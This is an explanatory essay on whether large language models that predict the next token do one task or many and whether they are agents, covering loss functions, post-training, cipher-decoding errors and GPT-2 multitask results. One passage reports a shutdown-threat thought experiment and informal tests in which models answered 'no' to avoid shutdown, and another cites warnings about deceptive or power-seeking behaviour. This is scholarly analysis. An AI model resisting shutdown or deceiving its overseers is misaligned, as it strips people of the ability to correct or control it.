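# Does a next-token predictor do only one task? Agency, and behavioural and structural tests of intelligence

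## How a next-token predictor works and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next piece of text in enormous quantities of existing writing. They then train it further, and people use the same network to translate, answer questions, write computer programs and prove theorems. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a system does one task or many, whether it is an agent, and what evidence could settle either question.

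### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Williamson's *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na". Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026).

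A next-token predictor takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" comes next, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and "the" now has 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

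The same multiplication works for a text of any length. For a text made of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, the product rule of probability gives

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

This factorisation is exact. Repeated next-token prediction yields a probability distribution over whole sequences, and every distribution over sequences corresponds to some next-token model, as *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) points out. In principle, the formula would fit a human novelist's output equally well. A finite network can represent only some of these distributions, but the phrase "next-token predictor" describes the form of a system's output and leaves almost entirely open how the system computes the probabilities.

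### Measuring a prediction

Training needs a number for how good the predictions are, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. At each position one takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages over all positions:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.01 at another. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69 and 4.61, and their average is 2.65. The loss is zero when the right token gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

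A network with random starting values spreads its probability roughly evenly across all tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about 10.8. Training lowers the loss, but never to zero, because even a perfect predictor cannot fully predict real text. The lowest possible loss is the *entropy* of the text, the average uncertainty that remains with the best possible probabilities.

The loss is calculated one token at a time, but lowering the total loss on a text is the same as raising the probability the model assigns to the whole text. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text.

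### Predicting text and producing it

A model that predicts text can also write it. A program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. With a chatbot, the user supplies the opening text, called the *prompt*, and the model's continuation is the reply. Developers can change how tokens are picked, for instance by always taking the most probable one or by shifting the odds towards likelier ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it. Bland prose from a chatbot may reflect the sampling settings more than what the model has learned.

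Predicting existing text and generating new text use the same network weights but differ in most other respects. When the network predicts an existing text, it can compute its predictions for all positions in parallel, and anyone can score them against the tokens that actually come next. When it generates, it runs separately for each new token, and the tokens already drawn, including any mistakes, become part of the context for later ones. If someone asks a question that nobody has asked before, no existing text determines the correct next token, and people judge the answer by whether it is true or useful. Some of the disagreement over whether these systems "only predict" arises because one side is thinking of prediction on existing text and the other is thinking of generation.

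### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The knowledge that helps predict the next token varies with the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, arithmetic helps complete "The square root of 4 is", while "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literature. Williamson's example is a missing symbol in a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. The surrounding paragraph shows that the symbol is almost certainly a point, but only a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be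 nearly sure which point. Williamson infers that a system very good at this must have some sort of understanding, but others dispute this inference. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which might respond to "Write an article about American football" by extending the sentence with "and its influence on television in America".

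Post-training turns the next-token predictor into something people can use. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss as pre-training but applies it to a chosen collection of instructions with good responses. This collection can be comparatively tiny. FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, used about 250 million tokens after pre-training on 2.49 trillion, roughly one ten-thousandth as many. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses in which a human or machine judge chose one and rejected the other, and makes responses like the chosen one more likely. In the last stage, the model works through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or logic puzzles, and training reinforces what led to correct answers. In the last two stages, the model is therefore trained to produce responses that a judge prefers or a checker accepts, rather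 than to match existing text. All three stages change the same weights that pre-training set, and Lin warns against picturing the result as a neutral core with a removable filter on top.

A post-trained model still outputs probabilities for the next token, so the name "next-token predictor" describes its output but not everything it was trained to do. Dalvi goes further and calls the name wrong, because a language model is a machine for outputting tokens, which people may train to predict or to do something else. A finished product also usually contains more than a model. Software around the model can treat certain outputs as commands, run a search or a program, and feed the result back in as new text. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to the web services of a genomics database. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools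 scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The tools did not change the predictor, so anyone making a claim about what "the system" can do has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

### From Shannon to current models

Next-token prediction is an older idea than the machines that now carry it out. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948), treated written language as a sequence of symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends on the ones before it. Shannon wanted to know how far messages could be compressed, since a sender can leave out whatever the receiver can predict. To show how such a process approaches English, he made samples by hand. For one of them, he opened a book at random, read until he found the current word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the procedure with that new word in another place.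 The sample included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is almost grammatical but meaningless. He went no further because the labour became enormous.

Three years later, Shannon had a person do the predicting. In the experiment reported in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is right about 18% of the time, but a subject who knew the previous 100 letters was right 80% of the time. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, against 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent. Pre-training gives a neural network much the same task. People were the first good next-letter predictors, and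 their skill at the task did not show what else they were.

For decades engineers built language models by counting. An *n*-gram model looks up how often each word has followed the previous few words in a large collection of text. Those few words can leave out context the model needs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in", where a model that uses two preceding words must predict the next word from "city in" alone, without "London". Using longer sequences does not solve the problem, because most of them have never occurred. Williamson searched Google for "tickled an echidna", for example, and found it nowhere on the web. The practical limit is about four or five words.

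Neural networks got round this by representing words and contexts as lists of numbers, so that a context nobody has written before can still resemble familiar ones. Neural language models had modest results from the 2000s until the breakthrough came with the transformer. This network design from 2017 handles long contexts well, and OpenAI, then a small non-profit, built its first GPT model on it in 2018 (*Generative AI & Fictionality*, 2026). A year later, OpenAI argued in its GPT-2 paper that a single text predictor could pick up many tasks without separate training for each. Until then, solving a language problem by machine had normally meant collecting labelled examples and training a dedicated program, but now one could type the question and let the model continue.

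Results from late 2026 show how far this has gone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force, can blow up in finite time. In early May, Williamson still thought it necessary to prepare slides persuading mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research. Williamson credits post-training with turning a raw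 predictor into something that can do mathematics at all.

### Three questions that are easily run together

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" are usually making three claims: that it does only one thing, that it is therefore not an agent, and that impressive outputs cannot be evidence against either conclusion because we already know the mechanism. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

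How many tasks the system does depends on what counts as a task. Provisionally, a task is a kind of problem with its own standard of success. A translation succeeds if it is faithful to the original, and a program succeeds if it runs and does what its user wanted, but one function can produce both. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify sentiment using only next-token probabilities. They give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability. People who agree about how the model works can still count its tasks differently. Counting training objectives gives one task, at least for a pre-trained model, while counting standards of success gives as many tasks as the model has uses.

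The number of tasks a system performs does not determine whether it is an agent. Provisionally, an agent chooses its actions because of what it represents as true and what it aims at, though accounts differ on how much this requires. A chess program plays only one game, but it selects its moves with a view to winning, which on some accounts is enough for agency. A spreadsheet serves hundreds of purposes, and nobody takes it for an agent. Lin holds that current models have wide competence without unified beliefs or intentions, and that words like "belief" should be used only for carefully specified functional roles. Dalvi thinks that one may regard each token as an action after a model has been trained on rewards. According to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in the International Business Times, Alpöge directed the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then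 made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Even if this report is accurate, that competence alone does not establish whether Claude was aiming at anything.

The remaining question is what evidence to use. A behaviour-based test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a structure-based test examines the internal states and computations that produce the outputs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in text from a language model, defends behaviour-based tests using the example of a thermostat. A thermostat is "just" a strip of two metals obeying physical law, but its response to temperature is real and measurable, and explaining how the strip produces that response doesn't make it any less regular. This seems right for claims about behaviour, which are the only claims the paper makes. It expressly disclaims any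 conclusion about cognition or belief.

Two quite different systems can also produce the same outputs. Williamson mentions a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 12,769 such sums, so a table of answers would match a perfect adder on every one. Researchers who looked inside the network found that it was using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. The table is just as good for someone who only needs the sums, but finding out whether a system computes its answers or looks them up requires examining its internal workings.

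## The case that it does one task

A system that does many tasks could produce text one token at a time, as could a system that does only one, so defenders of the single-task view need another premise. The best of them base it on training. Developers adjusted every weight in a pre-trained model to reduce one number, the cross-entropy loss. On this view, the model's purpose is to predict text, whatever people later use it to do.

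### The argument from function

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the most careful version of this idea in *Are Language Models Rational?*, which considers whether language models have beliefs. A quick argument that they do is that large models reliably answer questions such as what the capital of France is, so they seem to know things, and knowing something involves believing it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that people can learn from objects that carry information but know nothing. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed.

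Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a model's internal states represent the world at all. Hofweber and colleagues set that doubt aside and argue that representing something is still not believing it. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant represents something false, and nothing has gone wrong. Someone who believes it has made a mistake, even if the belief brings more confidence in the kitchen. With that distinction in place, the argument has six steps:

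1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. What a machine-learning model is supposed to do sets the standard of correctness for its internal states.
3. A pre-trained language model is supposed to do one thing, which is to give the next token the probabilities that its training text supports.
4. An internal state of such a model is therefore correct if it helps to produce those probabilities, and defective if it leads to wrong ones.
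5. A false representation can help to produce them.
6. So truth is not the standard of correctness for any internal state of a pre-trained model, and none of these states is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model may build a *world model*, an internal representation of the things and people behind the text, because that may be the most efficient way to predict the text. The representation may even be true, but its truth would matter only as a means to prediction. If a model were trained entirely on medieval astronomy, a representation in which the planets circle the Earth would help it predict that text, and by the standard in step 4 there would be nothing wrong with that representation.

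Much of the argument depends on what a model is "supposed to" do, which Hofweber and colleagues find it natural to identify with the target of its training. But they apply a different standard to models trained on carefully chosen text. They hold that a model may acquire the function of being truthful if developers selected its training text for truth, but not if the text merely happens to be true. The loss is the same in both cases, so the developers' purpose makes the difference. Developers usually pre-train a large model to get something that can answer questions and write programs, rather than to predict web pages. If purposes can give a model the aim of truth, they can presumably give it those aims too, and step 3 then fails for most existing models. A defender could insist that only the loss fixes a model's function, but would then have to give up the exception for selected text.

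The conclusion also does not extend to most chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference alignment, trains a model using people's ratings of its responses, and raters can reward truthfulness. Training then selects internal states partly because they contribute to true answers, so truth can become part of the standard for whether those states are correct, and the states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such models are also subject to norms of consistency. They think a camera could help make truth part of the standard too, if a model's internal states responded properly to what the camera showed.

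They are not sure that any of this connects a model to the truth closely enough. Raters reward what they believe is true, and a camera shows only how things appear, although human perception raises the same problem. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, so truth is at most one of several aims that this training could give a model. But if the exception is granted, the argument from function covers only models that few people use directly. Anyone who claims that ChatGPT does one task needs a separate reason to think that post-training left its function unchanged.

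### An objective without preferences

On the provisional definition, an agent needs aims as well as beliefs. In his 2023 essay *Role Architectures*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that next-token prediction doesn't give a model any aims. Training gave language models general competence, he says, without making them prefer one state of the world, or even one text, to another. He thinks this refutes researchers' long-held assumption that a highly capable AI system would be an agent with lasting goals.

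The cross-entropy loss scores predictions on a fixed body of text that the model cannot change, so the model can lower its loss by predicting the text better but not by making the text easier to predict. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose forecasts cannot affect the weather scores no better for preferring sunny days.

Post-training with rewards has a different structure. The quantity to be raised is

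$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for a response drawn from the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$, $R(y)$ for its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over such responses. The weights now influence which texts receive a score, so training favours weights that steer towards some results and away from others. Drexler makes the corresponding exception in a footnote, where he warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback could create strong and possibly perverse preferences. He also grants that even a model without such training can play the part of an agent, including a deceptive or power-seeking one, and in doing so effectively become one.

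Drexler also moves rather quickly from the training objective to the trained model. Pre-training does not reward a preference about the world, but it does not penalise one either, as long as the predictions stay equally good. Anyone who concludes that a trained network has no goals of its own has to explain why none could have arisen as a by-product.

*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a post on an AI safety forum by someone who disclaims any expertise in the field, offers such an explanation. It claims that training has tuned every part of the network to contribute to prediction, more thoroughly than any other process has ever optimised anything. The post distinguishes the network from the character whose words it produces, which the forum calls a *mask*, and sums up its view: "Masks (can) have goals. The model predicts next tokens." In the discussion below the post, its author argues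 that a goal can affect behaviour only by affecting which tokens come out. To have any effect, a goal outside the character would have to make the output differ from what the character would write. That would make the prediction worse, and training works against worse predictions.

In the post's example, someone will shut the network off forever unless its next token is "no". The network contains this information, but the character it is playing would reply with a line from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". According to the author, the network will produce the lyric and be shut off. Similarly, a network with vastly superhuman knowledge would still write fumbling, human-level text if that was the most likely continuation.

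One commenter tried the experiment with ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling the model to play a devoted fan of Astley and then threatening it with shutdown. The answer was "no" about two thirds of the time. Other commenters suggested that the model had treated the threat as cancelling the earlier instruction, that the character did not want to be shut down, or that people in stories usually give in to threats. Each of these explanations is compatible with pure prediction, but a model that was protecting itself would also have answered "no", so the outputs alone could not show whether the model was only predicting text or protecting itself.

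A commenter raised a more serious objection, arguing that some answers require planning. To name the best move in a chess position, a system must search through possibilities internally. The loss function doesn't specify the goals of that search, so the process could end up with preferences unrelated to prediction. The author replied that any such thinking belongs to the mask, and wondered whether the two of them were using the word differently. It seems they were. If "mask" covers all goal-directed computation that shows in the output, the model beneath it has no goals by definition, and no discovery about real networks could count against the claim.

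The author mostly sets post-training aside, expecting it to change which characters appear rather than create new goals, but is less confident about systems that learn by interacting with the world. Post-training on problems with checkable answers is closer to that kind of learning than to predicting a fixed text.

### Traces of prediction in the errors

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the single-task view to predict which questions a model will get wrong, which neither earlier argument does. ("Autoregression" is a technical name for next-token prediction.) They proposed treating a model that answers mathematical questions as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". If that is right, the model's accuracy should depend on how probable the correct answer is as text, even when a fixed rule alone determines the answer.

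Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode a message, one moves every letter back. McCoy and colleagues explained why probability might interfere by using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

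The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how probable that message is as writing, regardless of the code. For a solver that applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But suppose a slightly unsure solver gives the correct word, "chanted", a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, and "changed" is a hundred times as likely in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, so the wrong word scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually does.

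To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to swap in unlikely but grammatical words of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled everything between the first and last words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding rule is equally simple for all three kinds of sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When they asked it to put a reversed list of words back in order, the figures were 97% and 53%.

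A year later, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models from four companies. One of the largest gaps between probable and improbable answers was on a task that looks trivial, swapping every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. GPT-4 succeeded 83% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 2% when it was not. In the "chanted" example, which is also real, GPT-4 decoded a message saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons" as saying that they "were changed". On messages designed to elicit this error, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

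Accuracy also depended on how common the task itself was. Of the 25 possible shifts, 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web, partly because Julius Caesar used 3 and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with each of these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. Given a message with a shift of 10 about a professor who founded a newspaper, it answered with "To be or not to be". A person who can undo a shift of 13 can normally undo a shift of 12. GPT-4 was also far more reliable at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggested a more general method, but it too was best at 13.

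McCoy and colleagues argued only that some problems are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. They mostly didn't ask for intermediate steps. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, it did much better, but the influence of probability remained.

### Later models and later tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Researchers could now test whether a different training objective would remove the effect of answer probability. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The effect therefore remained, although o1 did nearly as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on probable sentences.

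The influence of task frequency had become much weaker. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the problems were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens that o1 used in its hidden reasoning. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

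*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports a related pattern in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models had to restore scrambled fixed expressions, and they recovered exactly 30.2% of the frequent ones, 19.5% of the mid-frequency ones and 9.9% of the rare ones. In a statistical model that also accounted for the structure of the scrambled expression, a one-standard-deviation increase in log frequency multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. This is weaker support than the ciphers give, because anyone can decode an unfamiliar sentence by following the cipher's rule. Restoring an idiom requires knowing it, so people would presumably also do worse on the rare ones.

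*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, November 2026) isolated the model's bias by removing the evidence. Griffiths had also worked on the original study. The researchers gave three small models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2, strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better supported than any other, but every model favoured some shifts. The larger Gemma model concentrated on a single shift, perhaps because of Caesar's shift of 3, while the Llama model spread its preferences more widely. The experiment shows that small models have such biases even when the question gives no reason to prefer one answer, but it does not measure how often these biases lead a stronger model to a wrong answer.

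### From a trace to a single task

The errors are good evidence that next-token prediction shaped these models, and the single-task view was useful because it led researchers to look for them. Someone who tested GPT-4 only on the skills that people want from it would have had no reason to compare a shift of 12 with a shift of 13. But a model could make the same errors while both following the rule of the cipher and leaning towards probable text when it is unsure of the result, much as a proofreader can misread "chanted" as "changed" while still checking the text.

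Even the low scores support this mixed description. A system that produced only probable text would almost never write "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", but GPT-4 correctly decoded about one in eight messages of that kind. The network was therefore responding to the code, which means that both factors in Bayes' rule affected its output. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode the cipher at all.

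The errors are also not specific to next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of sentences, and any statistical learner to do better on common tasks. People also process probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised, although McCoy and colleagues suspect that the effects are smaller in humans. They compare the errors to human back pain, which is a legacy of ancestors who walked on four legs but is not evidence that people don't really walk upright.

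Training o1 for correct answers greatly improved its performance on rare tasks, as one would expect if that training gave the model something further to do. This counts against the view that pre-training alone determines what a model does. McCoy and colleagues conclude that an account of a system has to include every kind of training it has had. Later models have also done original work despite a remaining bias towards probable text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May, though it calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled.

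The argument from function does not depend on the errors, and the errors do not support it. A pre-trained model that decoded every cipher perfectly would still have the single function of modelling its data, on Hofweber and colleagues' premises. Their claim is about the standard by which the model's internal states count as correct, while McCoy and colleagues' claim is about what caused its habits. Neither claim describes the computation inside the model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that this computation need not look like prediction even if prediction shaped it. McCoy and colleagues also think a single training objective is compatible with a wide range of learned skills, because predicting varied text gives a model practice in many of them, from summarising to addition.

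## The case that predicting text contains many tasks

People who take the opposite view point to the variety of text on the web. It includes translations, sums, recipes, computer programs and proofs, and a system that predicts all of it well has to predict each of these well. On this view, training a network to predict the next token sets it many problems at once.

### Tasks written as text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its standard form in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. A program built for one task, such as translating English into French, estimates $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$. A general system may have to translate a sentence for one user and summarise or correct the same sentence for another, so it needs to estimate $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$.

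Engineers had often handled different tasks by giving each its own component in the network. But a task can also be described in words. A translation example can be written as one sequence containing "translate to french", the English text and the French text. A reading exercise becomes "answer the question", followed by a document, a question and the answer. Predicting the output then means predicting later tokens from earlier ones, which a language model already does.

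Supervised training on labelled examples scores only the output tokens, while language-model training applies the same loss to every token in the sequence. A model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the output tokens as well as possible, so a model that minimises the language-model loss also minimises the supervised loss. Radford and colleagues called this setting slightly artificial and noted that it left open whether training gets close to the minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

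Ordinary writing rarely labels its tasks this clearly. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large model would learn from demonstrations that appear in text by chance, such as a news story that quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English, "Lie lie and something will always remain." They collected 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, trained GPT-2 to predict it, and tested the model on standard tasks without training it on any of them.

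On questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which, unlike GPT-2, had learned from more than 127,000 labelled answers. But GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without translated pairs. Even this score surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. They described the model's performance on such tasks as far from usable.

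### How a prompt selects a task

GPT-2 used the same weights for all these tests, and only the input text changed. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a summary online. Without this hint, the score for overlap with human summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so GPT-2 summarised poorly, but the hint clearly changed what it did. For translation, they gave the model several example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign.

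Probability theory shows why this should work for any good predictor. If $t$ stands for the tasks that a piece of text might be an example of, then

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_t p(t\mid\text{prompt})\,p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt},t).$$

Suppose a prompt contains "3 → 6" and then "7 →", and the only possible rules are doubling and adding three, which are equally common. A good predictor splits its probability evenly between 14 and 10. If the prompt also contains "5 → 10", that example rules out adding three, and all the probability moves to 14. The predictor has identified the task from its input, with no change to its weights.

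GPT-3, a much larger successor, made this kind of prompting famous. According to the essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The essay attributes this to training on text varied enough that the network learned how to learn from its context. A defender of the single-task view can accept all this and reply that working out the kind of document is part of predicting its text.

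### One loss, many parts

Training does push down a single number, but that number is an average over very different kinds of text. If $w_k$ is the share of tokens that belong to kind $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss on those tokens, the total is

$$L=\sum_k w_k L_k.$$

Suppose 1% of the training text is arithmetic, 5% is code and 94% is everything else. The table compares a starting model with two possible improved versions of it.

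| Kind of text | Share | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1% | 2.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| Code | 5% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Everything else | 94% | 2.500 | 2.500 | 2.484 |
| Total loss | | 2.420 | 2.405 | 2.405 |

Model A has become far better at arithmetic. A loss of 2 means that the right token typically gets a probability of about 0.14, and a loss of 0.5 means about 0.61. The chance of getting a three-token answer entirely right therefore rises from about 0.25% to 22%, but the total loss falls by only 0.6%. Model B reaches the same total by becoming very slightly better at everything else while staying as bad at arithmetic as before, so nobody could tell the two models apart from their total losses alone.

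Real models with almost the same loss can also differ in how well they do other tasks. In *Nexus* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two models with three billion weights on the same data. One was trained with a standard procedure, and the other with a procedure that favours adjustments that help with several sources of text at once. Their final losses were 1.606 and 1.602. The first model got 44% of a set of school mathematics problems right and the second got 59%. On harder mathematics they scored 32% and 40%. The second model did slightly worse on one set of graduate-level science questions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already found that larger models do better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and that models tend to keep improving at those tasks after their loss has stopped falling.

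The total loss is still informative in many comparisons. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which task performance follows a regular curve as the loss changes, so the loss is a reasonable guide when developers choose the size of a model or its dataset. It is less reliable when they change the mixture of text. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that the loss on text from a set of tasks was strongly related to accuracy on other tasks, while the average loss over the training sources was a much weaker guide. This is to be expected from a weighted sum, since most of the text it covers has little to do with the tasks.

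A network can learn arithmetic even though it matters so little to the total loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. A network can learn each piece suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, because the total adds up a great many of them. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) adds limited capacity to a similar picture. Training allocates the network's capacity to the most valuable skills across all kinds of text, and the skills it leaves out add to the loss on each kind. Both are simplified models of training, but both imply that a network learns rare skills late and that a small network may never learn them.

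### Predicting can be harder than writing

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, so a system trained on human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Yudkowsky's main example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only "8633" has to factor the number before it can confidently predict 89. Factoring a number this small is easy. With very large primes, multiplying is still quick, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty.

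Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing up an experiment records what happened, while the predictor has to foresee it. A person can spend an hour on a verse that the network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. Anyone can make a spelling error without trying, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, factoring, forecasting and understanding people are all parts of prediction, because predicting the next token sometimes depends on them.

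Readers of the forum where the essay appeared agreed with much of this but objected to the comparison with being human. One of them argued that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach, which depends on its size and design. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. Lacking that skill barely raises a model's weighted sum. Guessing a 20-digit prime one digit at a time gives a loss of about 46, but this adds only about three trillionths to the average over the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1's training text.

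Another reader replied that the essay was about incentives. The loss keeps rewarding better prediction after a model matches human ability, so human ability is not an upper limit. That reply seems correct, and it is enough to refute the assumption that a predictor can't surpass the people who wrote its training text. But it doesn't show that any particular model has learned any particular task, and the difficulty of the training task is not enough to support the essay's closing claim about how GPTs think.

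### Learning each task, or generalising

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building AI systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it has to do, as they had done for Go and StarCraft. Ngo compared this to electricity, a very general technology that still needs a separately designed appliance for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3.

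Ngo expected the first approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, as in driving. It would work less well for a job like running a company, because there are too few chief executives to provide the examples and each decision depends on too much context. People manage such jobs by reusing skills they learned for other purposes. Ngo treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks can be arbitrary.

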